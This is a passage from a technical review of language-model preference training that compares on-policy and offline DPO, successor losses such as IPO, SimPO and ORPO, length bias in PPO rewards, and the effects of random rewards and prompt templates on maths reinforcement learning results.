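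Sampling new responses from the model during training doesn't always help. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) set up artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on length. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, on-policy DPO learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO and PPO. When the reward favoured responses of typical length, all the methods did about equally well. An offline dataset contains few responses that the starting model almost never gives. As a model trained on-policy improves, it starts writing them, so the next round of pairs can compare them with one another.

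Tajwar and colleagues also found that the objective has a separate benefit. When the best responses were initially unlikely, training with a loss that lowers the probability of bad responses, as both DPO and PPO do, worked better than only imitating good ones. Tajwar and colleagues warn that on-policy DPO may not beat PPO in every setting.

The strongest evidence on modern models comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the model generating the responses with the latest version. The same reward model labelled the pairs in every chat run, and a program checked the answers in every maths run. Even the offline pairs came from the starting model, so they were out of date but not written by a different model.

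The comparison method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The chat and maths results come from separately trained models. Arena-Hard tests models on difficult user requests, and MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
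|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, responses generated once | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, generator updated every step | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

On AlpacaEval, GRPO beats offline DPO by 22 points, but online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, scores higher still, so the reinforcement learning loss doesn't explain GRPO's advantage on this test. On Arena-Hard, GRPO leads offline DPO by 16.1 points, and online DPO closes 12.2 points of that gap. The remaining 3.9 could come from GRPO's loss, though each score has an error margin of about 2 points. On MATH-500, the difference between online DPO and GRPO is within the noise.

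This is nearly a crossed experiment, but the offline GRPO cell is missing because Lanchantin and colleagues considered GRPO's theory unclear for stale responses. They also used only one starting model, and in some runs they updated DPO's reference copy along with the generator, so freshness wasn't always the only change. GRPO also lacks PPO's learned estimate of how well a response is going, and they ran it without PPO's correction for slightly outdated responses. The results make it likely that fresh responses explain most of PPO's advantage over DPO, but a direct test would need PPO in the last row.

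Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between the 30-point effect of fresh responses on AlpacaEval and PPO's 0.7-point lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. A win rate against another model's answers can rise a lot when style and helpfulness improve, whereas scores on knowledge benchmarks hardly change with preference training. Online training on chat prompts alone even lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a loss that would offset gains on other tests in an average over many benchmarks.

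A developer may not need to generate an entirely new preference dataset. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were low-quality, the same replacement raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

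## Do the successors of DPO beat it when all are tuned alike?

Researchers have proposed more than twenty variants of DPO since 2023, usually reporting that the new loss beats DPO on the same preference pairs. Most of these gains shrink or disappear when every method gets a comparable hyperparameter search. Even with equal tuning, losses that compare two responses with each other still do better than losses that judge each response separately, at least for some models.

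### What the new losses change

Three successors appear in many of the comparisons: identity preference optimization (IPO), SimPO and ORPO. To write them beside DPO, let $g_\theta$ be the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, according to the model in training, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap for the frozen reference copy. Let $\ell$ be a response's average log probability per token, and let $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log odds, where $p = e^{\ell}$. The losses for one pair are

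$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} &= -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} &= \Big(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} &= -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_c - \ell_r) - \gamma\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} &= -\ell_c - \lambda\log\sigma(o_c - o_r)
\end{aligned}$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap can grow without limit if the data always marks the same response as better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a way to address this kind of overfitting. IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap and penalises the model for overshooting it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5.

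In SimPO's loss, $\gamma$ is the target margin. Meng and colleagues removed the reference copy because DPO uses it in training, but the model writes text from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log probability than the rejected one in only about half of their training pairs.

The first term of ORPO's loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and the second raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss has a weight $\lambda$ but no $\beta$.

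The parameter $\beta$ needs very different values in different losses. DPO uses the total log probability of a response, while SimPO uses the average per token. If the totals of two 300-token responses differ by 30, their averages differ by only 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference copy that gives both responses the same probability, the number inside $\sigma$ is 3 for DPO but 0.01 for SimPO, before SimPO subtracts its margin. SimPO therefore needs a much larger $\beta$, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. They also say that tuning is crucial for all of these methods. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls tuning unavoidable and often expensive.

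### Eight losses with a proper search

ORPO is hard to compare with DPO because it has neither a separate SFT stage nor a temperature. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added both to ORPO and to aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a related method that evaluates the chosen and rejected responses separately.

The experiments began with the SFT stage. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. DPO scored 23.4% in the same setup.

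| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| After SFT, with the SFT term still in the loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| After SFT, without the SFT term | 24.1% | 16.4% |

Moving SFT out of ORPO's loss and into its own stage added 9.3 points, which brought ORPO level with DPO. Starting from an SFT model wasn't enough by itself, since ORPO did slightly worse when the SFT term stayed in the loss. In a second setup, tuning the new temperature instead of leaving it at 1 added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

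The two-stage version loses ORPO's main convenience, a single round of training. But the extra stage can be small, since most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5–10% of the usual SFT data.

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained every method from the same SFT model on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They searched over the temperature for every method and the learning rate for nearly all of them. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the number of hyperparameter combinations they tried on the 8B model.

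| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Combinations at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 18 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 7 |
| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 28 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 24 |
| ASFT, two-stage | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 24 |

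At 8B, IPO, SimPO and ORPO beat DPO by 0.8 to 1.4 points, with an error of about 0.8 points on each score. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is about 2 points either way. At 3B, all eight methods finished within 1.1 points of one another. The best settings differed widely between methods. On the 8B model, DPO did best with a temperature of 0.003 and SimPO with 1.0.

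IPO scored much higher on Mistral 7B after a hyperparameter search. In the paper that introduced SimPO, Meng and colleagues trained this model on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, and reported 11.8% for IPO and 21.5% for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model and datasets and got 24.5% for IPO and 23.1% for SimPO. SimPO's lead of almost ten points became a small deficit, mainly because IPO improved, though the experiments differ in other details, so tuning may not explain the whole change. SimPO still clearly led IPO on Arena-Hard, 22.3% to 15.9%, which is the best evidence that its loss function deserves some credit.

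### Comparing responses or judging them separately

The biggest gap in the 8B results is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response. Pairwise methods scored 5.1 points higher on average.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two labelled groups of four, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can produce. At 8B they got the same $p$ on raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. At 3B the four values were 0.057, 0.014, 0.014 and 0.443. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both AlpacaEval 2 measures and on Arena-Hard.

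Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the pointwise methods had at least as many chances to find a good setting at 8B as the pairwise ones. A more serious worry is that $p$ is only meaningful if the researchers chose the two groups before looking at the results. Further experiments reduce this worry by keeping the score the same and changing only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO and ASFT already form such a pair, since both use log odds, and Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more using the scores from AlphaPO and f-DPO. Each cell gives the pairwise result, then the pointwise one. The Llama columns show AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and the Qwen columns show average accuracy on six maths tests with checkable answers.

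| Score | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 10.7 / 10.6 | 28.3 / 20.8 | 29.7 / 29.0 | 32.8 / 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | – | – | 29.5 / 29.2 | 31.6 / 29.2 |
| f-DPO | – | – | 26.7 / 26.4 | 28.4 / 27.5 |

The pairwise loss does better in all eight comparisons, narrowly for the smaller model of each family and more clearly for the larger one. Both losses use the same data and score in each comparison, so the gain comes from the objective.

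Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the effect by prompt-specific bias, meaning that all the responses to some prompts get high scores and all the responses to others get low ones. This bias says nothing about which of two responses is better. A pairwise loss ignores it, as the Bradley-Terry loss does in reward modelling. For a pointwise loss such as ASFT's, with scores $r_c$ and $r_r$ and $\beta = 1$,

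$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$$

adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to both scores changes the loss by about $\varepsilon\,(\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r) - 1)$, which is usually not zero.

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 1 and −1 in one pair, and 4 and 2 in another. The model ranks both pairs correctly with a gap of 2, so a pairwise logistic loss is 0.13 for each. The pointwise loss is 0.6 for the first pair and 2.1 for the second, because it penalises the rejected response for having a positive score. Training therefore keeps pushing that score down, although the ranking is already correct.

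On this account, removing the bias takes capacity that the model could have used for harder comparisons. A small model on a hard task lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both types of loss do about equally well. On an easy task, a model has enough capacity to remove the bias and still make the harder comparisons, so the losses should differ only in cases between these two extremes.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on tiny neural networks that scored artificial responses. All the losses were equally accurate when the data had no prompt-specific bias. When the data had this bias, the pairwise losses did better than the pointwise ones in networks with three hidden units, but the results overlapped with one unit and converged with more than four. Pointwise training removed more of the bias. The Llama 8B models also kept more bias after pairwise training, but the 3B results were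 mixed.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't yet predict how large a model has to be before the gap appears. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched their toy networks to real models by how similar their results were, and they limit the explanation to training on fixed pairs. Among reward models, losses that score each response separately had mixed results.

### Twenty losses without a search

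Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested more losses than Gorbatovski and colleagues with far less computing, about 235 GPU-hours for the whole project compared with their 651 GPU-days. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 related losses, using five random seeds for each and preference pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K school maths problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no loss significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

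Results range from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, with DPO at 49.8%, a much wider spread than the roughly one point that Li concludes the choice of loss is worth. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO missed the corrected significance threshold, but with only five seeds, a real advantage of that size could easily miss it.

The SFT term in ORPO's loss, which held it back on AlpacaEval 2, may explain its lead on school maths. At this model size, plain SFT on GSM8K's reference solutions scored 54.4%, better than any of the preference methods in Li's main comparison. This is only a guess, because Li didn't test ORPO without the term, and SFT had the advantage of different training answers.

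A data-loading bug also kept the seed from changing the order of the examples, and 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Li found the bug, retrained five of the main methods at 1.5B with working seeds, and got the same ranking. That check included DPO, IPO and SimPO but not ORPO.

#### SimPO's settings

Li used what he describes as published defaults instead of tuning each loss, arguing that most practitioners do the same and that 20 separate searches would take too many resources. For SimPO, he set the temperature to 0.1 and the margin to 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend different values, and the default temperature in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is 2.0.

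The low temperature raises SimPO's target for the gap in average log probability between the chosen and rejected responses. This target is $\gamma/\beta$, the gap at which the number inside $\sigma$ reaches zero. With Li's settings the target is 5, so a typical token of the chosen response would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With a temperature of 2 and a margin of 1, the target is 0.5, or a factor of about 1.6.

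The low temperature also keeps the training signal from weakening much once the model ranks a pair correctly. The weight on each pair is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(\ell_c - \ell_r))$. As the gap $\ell_c - \ell_r$ grows from 0 to 1, this sigmoid factor falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with the usual settings but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's. SimPO therefore kept pushing to widen the gap on correctly ranked pairs almost as strongly as on the rest, which could well have damaged the model.

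Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 on maths, though with larger models and different pairs. SimPO did best at a temperature of 20, the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value. With that setting, it averaged about 1.3 points below DPO at both 7B and 14B. SimPO may be slightly worse than DPO on maths, but an 11.5-point deficit is probably due more to the settings than to the method.

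*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) compares objectives algebraically and finds that SimPO and ORPO reduce to the same form. This makes Li's ranking look even stranger, because SimPO finished last and ORPO first. Details that the reduction removes, or settings that it doesn't consider, evidently mattered a lot.

#### From last place to first

Li's most surprising result is that SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B. The usual, strict GSM8K score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. A lenient score also counts the correct number if it appears elsewhere in the text. The last column gives the lenient scores for the same 7B models.

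| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With lenient scoring, DPO comes first at 7B and SimPO drops to fourth of five. SimPO's lenient score is lower than its strict one, presumably because the lenient rule sometimes extracts the wrong number. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, but format seems to explain most of SimPO's rise to the top.

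Format matters even more at 3B. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under lenient scoring. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%, so whether SFT appears to help depends on the scoring rule.

Li also trained the 7B models differently from the 1.5B ones, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably didn't cause the reversal, but he didn't have the resources to check by training the whole 7B model.

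All of Li's models come from the Qwen 2.5 family, and all of the training data is school maths. The scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, and 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. Most of the difference between the methods was specific to the training task.

### Seventeen algorithms and a leading group

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B with 17 algorithms to summarise Reddit posts and give helpful and harmless replies. They searched for good settings across more than 3,500 runs, generally trying three values for each of three settings. They report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning were consistently the best. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, and best-of-N cloning imitates the best of several sampled responses.

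The table shows how often some of the trained models beat the SFT model they started from, according to a 7B judge.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. The gaps of ten points or more are still hard to dismiss. But IPO's place in the leading group is doubtful, because on the second task it barely beat the model it started from. DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so testing lower rates might have changed the ranking.

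This is compatible with the near-ties that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. Spangher and colleagues compared very different kinds of algorithm, including deep Q-networks, which were originally developed to play video games, so it would be surprising if they all worked equally well. They also used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, and fresh responses can improve DPO a great deal. None of the other direct preference methods they tested beat DPO on either task with the 7B judge. They didn't test SimPO or ORPO.

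The designs of the three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a ranking:

| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 DPO-family losses in the main comparison | 20 DPO-family losses, plus SFT and reinforcement learning | 17 varied algorithms |
| Settings per method | 7 to 36 at 8B | Fixed defaults for the 20 losses | Up to 27 |
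| DPO's training pairs | Fixed | Fixed | Collected during training |
| Model sizes | 3B to 14B | 0.5B to 7B | 2B |
| Main tests | Chat and maths | School maths | Summaries and chat |

Li's results on SimPO conflict with those of Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the temperature offers a good explanation. Their results on pointwise losses don't clearly conflict. Cal-DPO beat DPO by 2.4 points in Li's 1.5B experiment, but the difference wasn't significant, and Gorbatovski and colleagues also found no consistent pairwise advantage in small models.

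### A newer successor and its baseline

Papers proposing new losses still report large gains over DPO. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% for HyPO, a method that addresses pairs on which the reference copy prefers the rejected response. Suppose $g_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and training has raised $g_\theta$ to −1. The model still prefers the rejected response, but $g_\theta$ is already 2 higher than $g_{\text{ref}}$, so with $\beta = 1$ DPO's push on the pair has fallen to 12% of its maximum. HyPO replaces $g_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the push to 73%.

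The change is sensible, and with identical training settings HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. HyPO's headline result, an average lead of 8.9 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 across two Llama 3 models, also relies on an added margin and a stronger reference copy, already trained with SimPO. Without these two additions the lead was 4.7 points, so nearly half of the gain came from them, mostly from the stronger reference copy. DPO could use a stronger reference copy too, but the ablation doesn't include that run.

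Yuan and colleagues tuned their DPO baseline better than some earlier work did. With Mistral 7B, their DPO model scored 22.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the 15.1% that Meng and colleagues reported in a very similar setup. The 7.5-point gap between these two DPO baselines is larger than the 6.4-point lead that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO. However, Yuan and colleagues tried only two temperatures for DPO, 0.01 and 0.1. The best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found were lower, at 0.003 for Llama 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B.

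## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning survives a meaningless reward or a changed prompt?

In a 2023 study of helpfulness, PPO did about as well with a reward for length alone as with a learned reward. In a 2025 study of maths, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But a better prompt raises the untrained model's score by almost as much as the random rewards did, so the maths result needs a large correction. Correct rewards still have an advantage, most clearly on problems the model can't have seen.

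Both studies replaced the usual reward with a placebo objective, one that carries little or no information about the quality of a response.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between dialogue replies. PPO made outputs longer on all three, with the largest increase on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

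To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models within each bin. Improvement within bins made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length, but a version of PPO that stayed closer to the SFT model still gave only 15%.

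They then dropped the learned reward and rewarded length directly:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when response $y$ has exactly the target length $L$. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
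| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The differences between the first two rows are within the noise for 500 prompts, so the learned reward added little to what a length reward could achieve. The judges were language models, which Singhal and colleagues warn may themselves favour long answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the model trained for length won 56% of the time with 118-token answers, while picking the longest SFT answer won only 48% of the time with 141 tokens. The length reward therefore seems to have improved the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

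Singhal and colleagues trace most of the length bias to the reward models. The preferred response was the longer one in only 56–63% of pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. On Stack, they balanced the pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. PPO then produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and these beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. The gain came from data construction, since the losses stayed the same. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing, and on RLCD the resulting model beat standard PPO only 44% of the time.

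The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 corrects for differences in answer length. It uses a regression to predict the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. This correction can change which objective appears better, as it did for SimPO and DPO.

This correction doesn't change the reward model, so training can still make answers longer. It also doesn't correct for other preferences a judge may have regardless of content, such as for headings or a confident tone. It treats padding and useful detail alike, so an answer that is longer because it is more complete may lose credit it deserves.

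### Random rewards in maths

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each final answer, so training needs neither a reward model nor preference labels. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain |
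|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The coin flip is a cleaner test of a meaningless reward than the wrong answers are. Shao and colleagues took the wrong answers from questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, so this run also had different training questions. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers still gave the model some useful information, because many of those answers were close to the right ones and a response could match one only by giving a readable final answer.

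Other model families gave very different results. OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and uninformative rewards generally left the performance of Llama models flat or made it worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that needed little or no labelled data, and found that the gains on Qwen often did not appear in other model families.

### Templates and weak baselines

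A base model is trained to continue text, so researchers usually wrap each question in a template to make it answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math models with two common templates and with the bare question. The 7B model scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which a bare question would resemble more closely than a templated one.

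After training with each of the three options on a suitable set of questions, the 1.5B model averaged about 40% on five maths benchmarks.

| Template | Before training | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen | 24.2% | 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

A paper could therefore report a gain of 32 points or 7 points for nearly the same final performance. The template also changed how much the training questions mattered. A narrow set of questions limited the model's improvement with the R1 template, but with Qwen's template the best result came from easy school maths problems, which suggests that training was bringing out skills the model already had.

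The same correction shrinks the gains in *Spurious Rewards*. If the baseline is the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got without a template, the correct reward adds 9.5 points, rewarding wrong answers adds 4.5, the coin flip adds 1.8, and the box reward lowers the score by 5.8. This comparison is rough, because it combines two evaluation setups and the trained models might also do better with another prompt. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the coin flip's remaining gain could easily be noise, but the correct reward's probably isn't.

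Two other results support this correction. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to about 69%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that the apparent gains mostly returned the model to the score it had without a template. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reported more stable reasoning when the training prompt asked for answers in the format the base model already used.

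Understated baseline scores were common in 2025. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

Chance can also produce gains on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated each of nine models 20 times, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their scores. The American maths competition AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds more than three points. This noise makes small gains on AIME hard to trust, but it can't explain a 20-point gain on MATH-500.

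### Habits and clipping

A better prompt shows that the model already had the ability, but it doesn't explain how random rewards brought it out. If a group of $G$ responses gets rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, GRPO weights response $i$ by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If coin flips decide the rewards, $A_i$ is zero on average for good and bad responses alike. The rewards don't favour correct answers even when most rewarded answers are correct, because most penalised answers are then correct too.

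Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplified a behavior the model had learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues made the original model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same change lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points.

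Habits other than writing code also help. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 as much as before, and rewarding correct answers also still worked. Without that restriction, code use under correct rewards rose sharply, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so correct rewards seem to teach more than the habit of writing code.

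They attribute the amplification to clipping, a part of GRPO's loss that limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The limits on $\rho$ are usually 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only penalties for the token affect the update, and they lower its probability. Below 0.8, only rewards affect it, and they raise the probability.

For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so upward and downward pushes can both happen. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, and because a probability can't exceed 1, only the upward push remains. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely even when the rewards are random.

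Experiments on the effect of clipping have produced conflicting results. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy and code use rose with clipping but not without it, although other runs without clipping went up or down by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, changed little with random rewards and improved only with correct ones, while PPO and GRPO could drift considerably in either direction. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, it often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

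Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the unclipped part averages out to about zero with random rewards. A much smaller push in a constant direction could therefore still matter over hundreds of steps. In their revised paper of February 2026, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation, but in their first version they left the exact mechanism open. The conflicting runs make it hard to accept clipping as a complete explanation.

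### Fresh problems favour correct rewards

Random rewards might also help a model recall test questions from its pretraining data. To check for such memorization, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems.

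Wu and colleagues tested the rewards on clean data by generating random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The correct reward clearly did better here, but this isn't a perfect test of contamination. Arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so some habits that help on MATH-500 may be useless here. The correct reward also gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, while the random reward was a coin flip, so some of the advantage might come from more detailed feedback.

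Shao and colleagues' results on AIME don't have that second problem. On the 2024 questions, which the model could have seen, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The comparison is noisy because there are so few questions, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

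*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for evidence of the memory explanation and finds layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the analysis counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of the conclusion, because the model could also have improved by following the format or making fewer mistakes.

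### The starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the full explanation. Training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped run became unstable and the score dropped. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't make similar gains, so contamination isn't sufficient to produce them. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its R1 teacher show signs of contamination on this test, so the Llama result can't show that such gains occur without contamination.

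They propose that random rewards help models that are already accurate. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, correct rewards would give those responses a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ over the group's mean reward, and random rewards remove all of it on average. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why training is smoother for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve, because random rewards leave no average advantage for correct responses at any level of accuracy.

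*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from 2026. It tested saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in the model's development on newly generated school maths problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once the model entered mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also made large gains.

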